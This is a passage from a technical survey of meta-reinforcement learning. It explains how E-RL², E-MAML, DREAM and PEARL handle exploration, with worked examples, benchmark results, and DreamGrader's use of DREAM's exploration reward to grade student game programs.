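| Looks into the corridor and uses what it finds | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Looks into the corridor and ignores what it finds | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If the agent usually takes the known route, the baseline is 0.4 in RL² and 0.2 in E-RL². Turning into the corridor and using the result gets a credit of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 in RL², which makes the turn less likely. In E-RL² the credit is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, which makes it more likely. Both updates are correct for their objectives. The detour lowers the total reward over the two episodes, so it is worth taking only if reward in the first episode really doesn't matter.

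The last row matters early in training, when the agent has not yet learned to use a shortcut it has seen. As with Wang and colleagues' eleventh arm, RL² then discourages the turn by giving it a credit of −0.4, while E-RL² gives it zero credit.

The inputs that Stadie and colleagues list don't indicate which phase the agent is in, but with a fixed number of exploration episodes, the network can learn to count how many have ended. Exploration may also carry a penalty, because the formula discounts rewards by step count. If the count runs through the whole trial, each extra step of exploration means the scored rewards are discounted more. At $\gamma=0.99$, ten extra steps shrink them by about 10 percent.

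### Krazy World and the mazes

Stadie and colleagues designed a gridworld, Krazy World, in which an agent has to find out how its surroundings work before it can do well. There can be several goal squares, each giving a reward of +1, and the episode continues after the agent reaches one. Death squares end the episode. The agent slides across ice, needs a key to pass a lock, and jumps between teleporters. Some squares replenish its energy, and if it runs out, it can't move again.

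A new task can change which colour stands for which kind of square and what the agent's actions do, so the command for down might move it up, or move it several squares at once. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. A human player scored an average of 2.7 per world, and an ordinary Q-learning algorithm averaged 1.2 after 5 million steps of practice in each. An agent acting at random scored about 0.05.

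The second domain was a set of 20-by-20-square mazes. The agent starts on a random square, must reach a goal square, and loses reward whenever it hits a wall. Unlike Duan and colleagues' maze agent, it receives the state directly instead of images.

Each training run began with 32 training environments and 64 separate test environments. After each round of meta-training, the researchers let the agent adapt to the test environments and recorded its reward. MAML and E-MAML adapted with one gradient step. RL² and E-RL² ran three exploratory episodes, then two more whose rewards counted towards the reported result. The researchers repeated the procedure 64 times with randomly chosen training settings and averaged the reward curves.

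| Final rank | Krazy World | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E-RL² | E-RL² |
| 2 | E-MAML | RL² |
| 3 | MAML, close to E-MAML | E-MAML |
| 4 | RL² | MAML |

In Krazy World, E-MAML learned fastest over the first 10 million steps. E-RL² overtook it at around 14 million and levelled off by 25 million. MAML eventually did about as well as E-MAML but took much longer, so E-MAML's extra term mainly sped up training there. RL² did poorly and varied greatly between runs.

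In the mazes, E-RL² solved many of the layouts, while RL² and E-MAML solved one only occasionally. MAML typically learned to avoid the walls and little else. Stadie and colleagues suspect that the recurrent networks did better here because memory is more useful in a maze. These networks took much longer to learn that hitting walls reduced their reward, so their results were the worst early in training. Masking cannot be the main reason for this, because plain RL² also started slowly.

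Each E-version did at least as well as its original in both domains, but the size of the advantage is harder to judge, especially for E-RL². RL² trains on the reward from every episode, while E-RL² trains only on the reward after exploration, which is also what the test measured. RL² was therefore partly optimising reward that the test did not count. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper, published as *The Importance of Sampling in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), objected that it did not define its objective well. The main equation does not show that three exploratory episodes came before two scored ones, so the reviewer had to work this out from an appendix. The results were also averaged over random settings, which mixes how good an algorithm can be with how sensitive it is to its settings.

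### One goal and then no more

Stadie and colleagues examined the paths RL² took in Krazy World and saw the agent find a single goal square and then stop exploring. They also compared the four algorithms on what share of the tile types the agent visited, how often it died on a death square, and how many goals it reached. A good agent should try every tile type, step on a death square once to identify it, and avoid death squares from then on. E-MAML consistently checked the tile types most thoroughly. RL² tended to reach fewer goals, and E-MAML and E-RL² did better overall on these measures.

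The rules of Krazy World make it doubtful that the trial-return objective caused RL²'s early stop. They list no penalty for taking a step or dying. If a goal gives reward once per episode, an agent that has just collected it can look for another without risking the reward it already has. A second goal found in the first episode could then be collected in all the later ones too, so an agent that maximised trial return would keep looking. More likely, meta-training settled on a behaviour that reliably earned one reward and rarely came across anything better. Masking the rewards from the first episodes removes the immediate reward for that behaviour, which may be why E-RL² avoided it.

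The measures are rough, and Stadie and colleagues call them heuristic. An agent that wanders will touch many kinds of tile whether or not it uses what it learns from them. The number of goals reached is closer to a measure of performance, but it does not separate good exploration from good use of what the agent learned. Stadie and colleagues also compared reward before and after adaptation. All four algorithms improved, which shows that they adapted but not that they had explored well.

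### Whether the extra term is an exploration term

Stadie and colleagues originally felt that E-MAML's second term would make the agent more exploratory, since it ignores the reward of the early episodes. They then add that the validity of this interpretation "remains an open question". (In their closing remarks they even hope for future agents that "want" to explore, in contrast to agents that the objective forces to.)

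Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, took up the question by asking how much credit each early episode gets. In E-MAML, the change that would make an early episode more likely has the later return $R(\tau)$ as its multiplier. Rothfuss and colleagues derived an alternative from MAML's original formulation, in which the update is a gradient step on *expected* reward. Its multiplier, apart from the step size, is

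$$\big(R(\bar\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\big)^{\top}\big(R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\theta'$ are the updated weights. This is the inner product of two directions, the one in which the early episode moves the weights and the one that would further improve the updated policy. It is large when both are long and point the same way.

Suppose reward lies in one of four corners and the agent visits a different corner in each of four early episodes. Only the third visit finds the reward, and after the update the agent goes straight to that corner and receives a reward of 1. E-MAML multiplies the change for all four early episodes by this same 1. Under the alternative, the three unrewarded visits get no credit because their $R(\bar\tau)$ is zero, and the third visit, which produced the useful update, gets all of it. The effect of E-MAML's equal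 credit can average out over many tasks, but until then it makes the training signal noisy.

Rothfuss and colleagues also found that the original MAML code gave no credit to early behaviour. Standard software for differentiating a sampled policy gradient computes the first derivative of expected reward correctly but omits part of the second, including the credit for early samples. *MAME* (2019) likewise starts from the premise that MAML optimises the policy after the update but ignores which early episodes lead to good updates.

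A test of this used a plane with reward only near one corner and allowed the agent three gradient steps. MAML did not learn to search and failed. E-MAML learned to explore along long but random paths, and its adapted policy narrowly missed the target. An agent trained with the paper's own estimator, a less noisy approximation of the alternative above, visited all four regions in a consistent pattern and then reached the goal.

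This gives E-MAML's name some support, because its extra term produced exploration where MAML had none, though the exploration was poorly directed. However, the evidence is a picture of paths in one simple environment. It is also hard to judge the policies before and after the update separately when the agent takes three gradient steps, because, as Stadie and colleagues note, several gradient steps can account for part of the exploration.

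On six simulated locomotion tasks, MAML and E-MAML performed about equally. Rothfuss and colleagues take this as a sign that E-MAML's credit assignment is ineffective. But in these tasks a simulated body must run in a given direction or adjust to changed dynamics, and when every movement in the right direction is rewarded, ordinary running already reveals the task. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the methods compare on tasks that require search. Stadie and colleagues had already dismissed one of the simulated bodies, the half-cheetah, as a weak benchmark that an agent can master in a few gradient steps from a random start.

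### A correction to the correction

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) reversed part of this verdict in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*. They point out that a real agent computes its step from the particular episodes it collected, not from expected reward. Once those episodes are fixed, so is the step, and ordinary differentiation gives its derivative correctly. The extra second-derivative term that Rothfuss and colleagues wanted to restore belongs to an idealised update on expected reward, and including it biases the training signal.

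MAML does not correct for the fact that the starting weights also determine which episodes the agent collects. E-MAML's second term makes this correction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues derived the term in 2017, before Stadie and colleagues interpreted it in terms of exploration.

Vuorio and colleagues checked this with agents that learned bandits by gradient steps. Meta-training chose one learning rate for the early steps and another for the late ones, and these rates set how the agent divided its time between exploring and exploiting. With the correction, training from nine starting points converged to the same local optimum as a slow but unbiased method. Training moved away from that optimum without the correction, and also with DiCE, an estimator that includes the additional second-derivative part.

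The unbiased estimate is noisier because it multiplies the later return by the probability of the whole batch of early episodes. The noise therefore grows with the number of episodes in the batch, although more data would normally make an estimate steadier. In the bandit experiment, its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest biased estimate. In a gridworld, the correction seemed to help when training traced only a short stretch of the agent's learning, but it made training very slow over longer stretches.

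Implementations of E-MAML reduce this noise by dividing the extra term by the batch size. Vuorio and colleagues note that the original paper does not justify this step. With 20 early episodes, the term has a twentieth of its proper weight, so disappointing results for E-MAML, such as the tie in locomotion, may be partly due to the term being too weak to matter. However, Beck and colleagues conclude that the high variance of the unbiased estimate often outweighs the harm from leaving out the correction, and that biased estimators like the one in *ProMP* can balance bias and variance better. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that errors in the second derivative are only one source of bias, and that in some tests correcting another source mattered just as much.

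The extra term is therefore best understood as credit for collecting useful data, with no bonus for visiting new places. If all early episodes led to equally good updates, the term would average to zero and the agent would have no reason to explore. When some episodes lead to better updates, the term favours them, and whether that looks like exploration depends on the tasks.

### When masking helps and what it costs

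E-RL² avoids these difficulties with second derivatives because it needs only the ordinary policy gradient through a recurrent network. The mask is also easy to add to an existing system. E-RL² later served as a baseline for DREAM, and some language-model search agents from 2026 also mask early rewards.

Beck and colleagues explain that the mask can help when reward arrives at almost every step, because training can otherwise settle on collecting it immediately, and the agent never makes the detour that would lead to more. If the robot cook got a small reward for each potato it peeled and a large one for a finished dinner, it could learn to start peeling at once and never open the cupboard with the pots. With the first evening masked, peeling earns nothing that evening, but finding the pots can still improve the next dinner.

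Ignoring reward from the exploratory episodes makes the learning signal sparser. Stadie and colleagues use three exploratory and two scored episodes, so the algorithm learns only from rewards in the last two. If an untrained agent reaches a task's single distant goal once in 100 episodes, about 5 percent of trials contain the reward somewhere in their five episodes, but only about 2 percent contain it in the two scored ones. Masking the early rewards makes such a task harder to start learning, and it removes no distraction, because the task has no dense early reward.

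The agent is also not directly penalised for taking risks during a free exploration phase. Beck and colleagues note that this lets it take more of them, which wastes training resources when the risks materialise. In Krazy World, an agent that dies in an exploratory episode loses only the information it could have gathered in the rest of that episode. A robot cook trained this way would lose no reward for breaking plates on its first, exploratory evening, unless the damage carried over into later episodes or the designer counted it separately.

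Masking also leaves learning to explore and learning to exploit dependent on each other. As Beck and colleagues describe it, the cook can learn to prepare a meal only once it has found the ingredients, but it gets credit for finding them only if a meal results. Similarly, E-RL² gives the maze agent no signal that looking into the corridor was worthwhile until the agent happens to look and use what it saw in the same trial.

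## DREAM and separate objectives for exploring and exploiting

In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) introduced DREAM, an algorithm designed to break the mutual dependence between learning to explore and learning to exploit. Like E-RL², DREAM aims to maximise return after an exploration phase whose rewards don't count, but it trains exploration and exploitation on separate objectives.

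In DREAM, a trial consists of one exploration episode and then $N$ exploitation episodes. An exploration policy $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ acts in the first and leaves a record $\tau^{\text{exp}}$ of the states, actions and rewards it met. An exploitation policy $\pi^{\text{task}}$ acts in the rest. The goal is to maximise

$$J(\pi^{\text{exp}},\pi^{\text{task}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p(\mu),\;\tau^{\text{exp}}\sim\pi^{\text{exp}}}\left[V^{\text{task}}(\tau^{\text{exp}};\mu)\right]$$

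Here $\mu$ identifies the task, $p(\mu)$ is the task distribution, and $V^{\text{task}}$ is the exploitation policy's expected return over the $N$ later episodes, given the record.

### Why a single signal stalls

In one task that Liu and colleagues designed, an agent in a simulated 3D room has to fetch an object of the right colour. A sign on the far side of a barrier shows whether that colour is red, green or blue. The agent gets +1 for the right object, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for fetching nothing. During the exploration episode, it can walk round the barrier and read the sign.

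At first, the exploitation policy hasn't learned to use the colour on the sign. If it fetches an object of the right shape and picks the colour at random, it is right one time in three and earns −1/3 on average. It therefore learns to avoid the objects, because a return of 0 is better than −1/3. The return is then 0 whether or not the agent has read the sign, so reading it earns no credit. And since the agent rarely reads the sign, the exploitation policy rarely has a chance to learn what the colours mean.

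A simplified calculation shows how weak the signal becomes. Suppose the agent reads the sign with probability $p$. If it does, it fetches the object of that colour with probability $u$, and otherwise it fetches nothing. The expected return of an exploitation episode is then $pu$. The slope of this return is $u$ with respect to $p$ and $p$ with respect to $u$, so each skill improves slowly while the other is poor. If both probabilities are 0.01, doubling the rate of sign-reading raises the return from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which training can hardly distinguish from noise. If $u$ were 0.9, the same change would add 0.009.

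In this version, reading the sign barely changes the return at the start of training, but never lowers it. Reading would lower the return if an agent that had read the sign tended to fetch the wrong object. Liu and colleagues describe the whole difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem that leaves end-to-end training, which trains both skills from the final return alone, stuck in local optima.

### Learning to exploit without exploring

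DREAM first trains exploitation without relying on exploration. During meta-training, it receives a problem ID that identifies the current task, which can be as simple as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that task. With the ID as input, the exploitation policy can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning to fetch the red object in one room and the blue object in another, even if the agent hasn't yet read a sign.

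After training, the agent has no ID for a new task, so it has to replace the ID with information it gets by exploring. Training the exploration policy to work out the ID could make it gather useless information, because an ID separates tasks that differ in any way, including ways that don't affect what the agent should do. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that studies the decorations on the wall, which may reveal which kitchen it is in but don't help it cook.

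DREAM therefore passes the ID through an encoder, which produces a shorter description $z$, and the exploitation policy sees only $z$. The encoder and the policy learn together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p(\mu),\;z\sim F_\psi(z\mid\mu)}\left[V^{\text{task}}_\theta(z;\mu)\right]-\lambda\,I(z;\mu)$$

$F_\psi$ is the encoder with weights $\psi$, $\theta$ are the weights of the exploitation policy, and $V^{\text{task}}_\theta(z;\mu)$ is that policy's expected return when it acts on $z$ in task $\mu$. The last term is an information bottleneck. $I(z;\mu)$ is the mutual information between the description and the ID, or how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $\mu$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

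If 24 equally likely tasks each need different behaviour, the description has to carry $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. If the rooms also come in ten wall colours, there are 240 tasks and a full ID carries about 7.9 bits. The 3.3 bits for wall colour do not increase the return, but each incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so the best encoder drops them.

In practice, the encoder computes a vector $f_\psi(\mu)$ from the ID and adds random noise of a fixed size to get $z$. The penalty then reduces to the squared length of $f_\psi(\mu)$, which is smallest when the vector is zero. The encoder therefore moves two tasks far enough apart to be distinguished through the noise only if this increases the exploitation policy's reward.

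### Information gain as a reward

The exploration policy's job is to produce a record from which $z$ can be recovered. Its objective is the mutual information between the two:

$$I(\tau^{\text{exp}};z)=H(z)-H(z\mid\tau^{\text{exp}})$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the description before exploring, and $H(z\mid\tau^{\text{exp}})$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly in a large task, so DREAM trains a decoder $q_\omega(z\mid\tau)$, with weights $\omega$, to predict $z$ from the record. Any decoder gives a lower bound:

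$$I(\tau^{\text{exp}};z)\;\geq\;H(z)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\omega(z\mid\tau^{\text{exp}})\right]$$

The bound gets tighter as the decoder improves. The exploration policy does not affect $H(z)$, so it only has to increase the second term, the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true description at the end of the episode.

A score at the end of the episode would still leave the algorithm to find out which step was the useful one. But the final log-probability is the initial one plus all the changes along the way, so DREAM pays out each change when it happens:

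$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\log q_\omega(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q_\omega(z\mid\tau_{:t})-c$$

Here $\tau_{:t}$ is the record up to step $t$, and $c$ is a small penalty per step that encourages the agent to finish exploring early. If the decoder also uses noise of a fixed size around a predicted value $\hat z_t$, the reward becomes, up to a scaling factor,

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\lVert z-\hat z_{t}\rVert^2-\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert^2-c$$

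which is the amount by which the last step reduced the squared error of the prediction.

Suppose the description is a single number, and its value for this room is 2. Before the agent reads the sign, the decoder predicts 0, so the squared error is 4. Afterward, the decoder predicts 1.9 and the error is 0.01, so that step earns 3.99 minus the penalty $c$. Reading the sign again doesn't change the prediction, so it earns $-c$. The agent can't collect the reward repeatedly by forgetting and relearning, because forgetting raises the error again and earns a negative reward of the same size.

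DREAM rewards the sign-reading step immediately, even if the exploitation policy would still make poor use of the sign. Task reward is no longer needed as evidence that an exploration step was useful. A plain gradient step in E-MAML can't use a floor plan on a wall, but in DREAM seeing the plan earns an exploration reward if it helps to predict $z$. The exploration policy needs a memory because the value of a step depends on the whole history so far.

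After meta-training, DREAM explores for one episode, the decoder turns the record of that episode into a description, and the exploitation policy acts on it. Beck and colleagues note that DREAM trains the two policies at the same time for stability, although it could train the exploitation policy first. They also note that in every other exploitation episode, DREAM replaces the encoder's description with the decoder's, so that the exploitation policy learns to act on the imperfect descriptions it will receive later.

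### What the consistency result guarantees

Splitting an objective in two can easily change its solution. Liu and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen here, under certain conditions. If every part of DREAM reaches its optimum, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p(\mu),\;\tau^{\text{exp}}\sim\pi_*^{\text{exp}},\;z\sim q_*(z\mid\tau^{\text{exp}})}\left[V_*^{\text{task}}(z;\mu)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p(\mu)}\left[V^*(\mu)\right]$$

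The stars on the left mark the optimal policies and decoder, and $V^*(\mu)$ is the best return an agent can get if it knows the task from the start. DREAM's agent gets the same return on average, even though it has to find out what the task is.

The proof assumes that every task is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get from any state to any other. It also requires a long enough exploration episode and networks expressive enough to represent the optimal policies, encoder and decoder. Liu and colleagues point out that several exploration episodes can replace the ergodicity assumption, because the agent returns to the start each time.

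Much depends on the assumption that the episode is long enough. When the agent has time to learn everything relevant, the order in which it learns doesn't matter. In a short episode the order matters, and information gain is an unreliable guide to what the agent should learn first. Suppose the agent has time for only one of two detours. One reveals which of 16 shelves holds a spice that slightly improves a meal, and the other reveals which of two cupboards holds the only pot. The first yields four bits and the second yields one, but finding the pot is worth much more. The bottleneck only partly corrects for this, by dropping facts whose value is less than the penalty $\lambda$ places on encoding them. Beck and colleagues likewise warn that DREAM may be suboptimal when there are too few free episodes to explore sufficiently.

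End-to-end training has the same optimum in principle, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. DREAM's advantage has to come from reaching it sooner.

### A bandit in which one action reveals the task

Liu and colleagues analysed a small bandit to measure that advantage without the complications of neural networks. Each episode consists of one action. In the exploration episode, the action $a^*$ reveals the task, and every other action reveals nothing. In the exploitation episode, one action, which depends on the task, earns 1 and the rest earn 0. An agent can be sure of earning the reward only if it explores with $a^*$.

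Both algorithms use tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of what each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. The algorithms differ in the target for the exploration estimates. The tabular version of RL² uses

$$Q^{\text{exp}}(a)\leftarrow\max_{a'}Q^{\text{task}}(\tau_a,a')$$

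where $\tau_a$ is what the agent observes after exploring with $a$. An exploratory action is worth as much as the exploitation policy currently makes of it. DREAM uses

$$Q^{\text{exp}}(a)\leftarrow\log q(\mu\mid\tau_a)$$

so an action is worth as much as it helps the decoder identify the task.

Suppose there are ten actions and ten equally likely tasks, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the agent does not yet rate $a^*$ highest. It then tries $a^*$ about once in 100 trials, and about once in 1,000 trials for any particular task. The exploitation policy hasn't learned what the revealed task requires, so if it chooses at random, it finds the rewarded action one time in ten. For a given task, the agent therefore sees $a^*$ lead to a reward about once in 10,000 trials. After an uninformative action, the agent can still guess, and if each task rewards a different action, it will be right a tenth of the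 time. It gets plenty of practice at this, so its estimates for the uninformative actions settle near 0.1 while its estimate for $a^*$ is still close to zero.

DREAM's decoder doesn't depend on what the agent does in the exploitation episode. The agent first tries $a^*$ after about 100 trials, and the decoder receives the revealing observation along with the correct ID. The log-probability of the correct ID for that task can then rise from $\log(1/10)\approx-2.3$ towards 0 when the agent takes $a^*$, while it stays at −2.3 for uninformative actions. The exploration policy soon favours $a^*$, and the exploitation policy then gets the revealing observation in most trials.

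Liu and colleagues proved a general form of this result, in which the agent needs a particular sequence of $H$ exploratory actions. DREAM learns the optimal exploration policy with fewer samples than RL² by a factor of at least the order of

$$|\mathcal{A}|^{H}\,|\mathcal{M}|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{M}|$ the number of tasks. For ten actions, ten tasks and $H=1$, that is a factor of 100, give or take a constant. With three exploratory steps it is 10,000.

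The gap is real, but DREAM sees the correct ID after every exploration episode, while RL² has only reward. Part of the saving could therefore come from these labels rather than from separate objectives. Giving an end-to-end method the same labels would test this.

### PEARL and exploration by guessing the task

PEARL avoided end-to-end exploration before DREAM did. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* as a learned version of posterior sampling (Thompson sampling over whole tasks). Hoppmann and Scholz report that researchers still often use PEARL as a benchmark for other algorithms.

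PEARL keeps a distribution over a task description $z$, much like a belief. At the start of a trial, it draws one value of $z$ and acts for the whole episode as if that value were correct. Then it updates the distribution from what it observed and draws again. Each observed transition contributes a Gaussian factor to the distribution, so the order of the observations doesn't matter, and the draws get closer together as evidence accumulates. PEARL trains the encoder that infers $z$ on the errors of the network that predicts future return, with no reward for gathering information.

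Holding on to one guess for an entire episode is a big improvement over random movement. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a simulated point robot with a goal somewhere on a semicircle and a reward only near the goal. The robot went to one plausible goal after another and began to adapt after about five episodes on average. When the researchers replaced the distribution with a single best estimate, the only randomness left was in individual movements, and the robot could not solve the task. (They gave the robot a dense reward during meta-training, because training on the sparse one would have meant solving many sparse-reward tasks from scratch.)

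In this task, trying a goal is also the best way to find out whether it is the right one. Beck and colleagues describe a case where it is not, in which a robot cook looks for a stove along a curved counter. The cook would search most efficiently by following the counter until it finds the stove. With posterior sampling, it instead walks straight to one possible place, returns to the start at the end of the episode, and then walks to another.

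The sign in the 3D room makes the problem worse, because PEARL never visits it. If PEARL guesses that the colour is red, it follows the best policy for red, which is to walk to the red object. Reading the sign is unnecessary under that policy because the colour is already assumed, and the same holds for green and blue. Ordinary Thompson sampling fails to pull Wang and colleagues' eleventh arm for the same reason.

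PEARL can still learn something by fetching the wrong object. If fetching ends the episode and the agent remembers the result, it has a one in three chance of fetching the right colour during exploration, and it then earns 1. Otherwise two colours remain, and a guess between them earns 0 on average. The expected return is therefore 1/3, compared with 1 for an agent that reads the sign. More meta-training can't close this gap, because the calculation already assumes perfect policies and a perfect belief.

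Another family of methods does reward the agent for gathering information, but for any information about the environment, whether or not the exploitation policy needs it. Beck and colleagues describe exploration rewards that increase as the agent gets better at predicting transitions, meaning what its actions will do. If a building has four useful lifts and forty that lead only to storage rooms, the agent can gain ten times as much reward from learning where the forty go as from learning where the four go. With unlimited time it would learn about the useful lifts too, but in a single episode it probably won't.

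DREAM rewards information gain about the task, as other methods do, but differs from them in its bottleneck. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), presented at the same conference as DREAM, also learns an exploration policy separately from the exploitation policy, and is designed for sparse-reward tasks. According to Beck and colleagues, it too rewards information gain about the task.

### Buses, maps, fridges and a sign

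Liu and colleagues built new benchmarks because the usual ones, such as simulated running, hardly test exploration. In the new benchmarks, the useful exploratory actions differ from anything the agent does when it exploits. Each episode also has its own goal, which the agent can see, so exploration has to prepare the agent for any of several goals.

The first two benchmarks share a gridworld with four possible goal locations. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and the agent receives a reward of -0.1 for each step and +1 for reaching the goal. Four coloured buses each take the agent close to a different goal, and their destinations vary between tasks, giving 4! = 24 arrangements. The "distracting bus" version adds grey buses, which also have varying destinations but never help the agent. In the "map" version, the agent can touch a map that reveals all the coloured buses' destinations at once.

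In the cooking benchmark, three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, which makes 64 possible kitchens. The agent can learn what a fridge contains only by taking something out. A recipe names two ingredients to put in a pot in a set order, and the agent earns reward for handling the right ingredients and loses reward for handling the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues held some kitchens out of training to test generalisation. The last benchmark is the 3D room with the sign, where the agent sees only images of 80 by 60 pixels.

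The DREAM paper compares its method with E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT. IMPORT is a useful comparison because it also receives problem IDs during training. It trains one shared policy on both descriptions computed from the ID and descriptions inferred from experience, and pushes the inferred descriptions to match the computed ones. But it still learns to explore from return alone. For PEARL, the paper calculates the return of perfect Thompson sampling, so a poor result could not be due to weak training.

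| Benchmark | What DREAM learned to do while exploring | DREAM's return | E-RL² | IMPORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting bus | Ride the coloured buses, ignore the grey ones | Optimal | Same as no exploration | Same as no exploration |
| Map | Touch the map, then end the episode | Optimal | Same as no exploration | Same as no exploration |
| Cooking | Check every fridge | Near-optimal, also in new kitchens | About a third of DREAM's, slightly above no exploration | Worse than E-RL² |
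| 3D sign | Walk round the barrier and read the sign | Near-optimal | Close to 0, same as no exploration | Close to 0, same as no exploration |

In the bus and map tasks, E-RL² and IMPORT walked to the goal. VariBAD learned more slowly, reaching the same suboptimal return after about 3 million steps, whereas DREAM had needed fewer than 1 million. In the 3D room, the end-to-end agents avoided all the objects, which is the best an agent can do without reading the sign. Perfect Thompson sampling also fell short of the optimum in the gridworlds, because an agent that spends an exploration episode riding one bus to one goal doesn't learn which buses go to the other three.

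IMPORT's results answer much of the objection about labels. IMPORT had the IDs and still didn't explore, and in the kitchens it could cook when given the ID but failed without it. Labels therefore help exploitation but aren't enough for the agent to learn to collect the information. The comparison is imperfect, since IMPORT also differs from DREAM in other ways.

To test the bottleneck, Liu and colleagues removed it and ran the distracting bus task again. The exploration policy then wasted time on grey buses, and the return was low. The grey buses' destinations are part of the problem ID, and without a penalty on information, training did not push the encoder to leave them out.

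These benchmarks suit DREAM well because each has a small set of facts that the agent can learn completely in one episode, and exploring carries no penalty. The experiments show that end-to-end training can miss a simple and very valuable exploratory action, but they do not measure how often real-world tasks have this form.

### What DREAM requires of the designer

Problem IDs are easy to provide when the designer generates the training tasks, because the simulator records which room it has loaded. They are harder to obtain for a robot that learns in people's homes, where a kitchen may change from week to week. An ID written as a list of zeros with one 1 works only for a finite set of training tasks that come up repeatedly. If every trial brings a new task, the designer has to describe tasks by their properties, such as the coordinates of the stove and the refrigerator. Other methods need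 less information. PEARL, for example, stores experience separately for each training task, so its episodes must be grouped by task, but it needs no description of the task.

DREAM also requires an exploration phase of fixed length in which performance doesn't matter. Beck and colleagues point out that a robot cook whose first meal counts may do better to look for utensils while the water boils. DREAM can't mix exploring and exploiting in this way, because its exploration policy isn't trained to earn the task's reward and its exploitation policy needs a description of the task from the start. If the exploration episode ends too early, the exploitation policy receives a vague description, although it was trained mostly on precise ones. First-Explore, which also uses two policies, sets the number of exploratory episodes after training.

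Large-scale end-to-end training is an alternative to DREAM's approach. Beck and colleagues cite a large DeepMind agent that learned complicated exploration this way, though it took a curriculum of gradually harder tasks, training from an earlier version of the agent, and a very large number of samples. They suspect that its tasks may not have posed a hard version of the problem. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration and exploitation don't need separate objectives. Liu and colleagues would agree that a single objective can work in principle. The disagreement is about whether an agent trained on one learns to explore well in practice. Rentschler and Roberts' experiments don't settle this, since they did not test actions that give up reward for information.

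The mutual dependence is probably much weaker for language-model search agents trained with early rewards masked, an option in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026). A pretrained language model can already make some use of a relevant document it finds, so $u$ in the earlier calculation starts well above zero.

### Grading student programs

*Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration* (Liu, Stephan and colleagues, 2022), published a year after DREAM, applied DREAM's exploration reward to grading student programs. Students on the teaching platform Code.org program a simple game called Bounce, in which a paddle hits a ball into a goal. A teacher has to play each game to find the mistakes, and the paper's system, DreamGrader, learns to play the games instead.

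Each student's program is a task, and the list of its errors takes the place of the description $z$. Exploration consists of playing the game, and exploitation is a single prediction of which errors it contains. There is no need for a bottleneck, because the list already contains only what the grader has to know. A classifier $g$ estimates the probability of each error from the game so far, and the exploration policy earns

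$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\log g(y\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log g(y\mid\tau_{:t})$$

where $y$ is the correct label. One possible error is that the player's score doesn't go up when the ball enters the goal. About 12 percent of the training programs have it, so the classifier starts at 0.12. If the ball goes in, the score stays the same and the classifier moves to 0.95, that step earns $\ln(0.95/0.12)\approx2.1$. Hitting the goal a second time earns almost nothing. The agent learns to aim for the goal once.

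The grader was trained on 3,556 labelled programs, half a percent of a collection of 711,274 real submissions, and tested on others. It checked for eight types of error. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the grader finds.

| Grader | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| DreamGrader, one exploration policy per error | 94.3% | 84.6% |
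| DreamGrader, one policy for all errors | 91.3% | 70.8% |
| Trained only on accuracy at the end of the episode | 84.8% | 36.6% |
| Earlier play-to-grade method | 75.5% | 26.1% |

The fourth row is equivalent to training with RL². It uses the same labelled programs as DreamGrader, so this comparison isolates the effect of rewarding information at each step much better than the bandit experiment does. Even with one policy for all errors, DreamGrader's F1 score was almost twice as high. The accuracy figures make the difference look smaller than it is because any given error is absent from most programs. A grader that never reported the scoring error above would be right about it 88 percent of the time.

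DreamGrader has similar accuracy to the human volunteers but raises more false alarms. About 77 percent of the errors it reported were real, compared with 95 percent for the humans. The human figures are rough because they come from nine volunteers who each graded the same six programs. The volunteers could play a game up to 40 times, while DreamGrader had one episode per type of error. DreamGrader struggled most when a faulty program put several balls in play at once and made it hard to tell which event had changed the score.

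The system took about a second per program, while the volunteers averaged three minutes. When Liu, Stephan and colleagues varied the speeds of the ball and paddle, accuracy fell to about 89 percent, with little difference between speeds that had occurred in training and those that hadn't. They also tried Breakout, with 64 programs they wrote themselves. The hardest error to find lets the ball get stuck inside the paddle when the paddle hits it from the side. DreamGrader learned to trap the ball deliberately and graded 30 of 32 test programs correctly. Its main drawback is that it needs thousands of labeled programs before it can help, and few teachers with a single class could mark that many by hand.

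## First-Explore and the recombining of two policies

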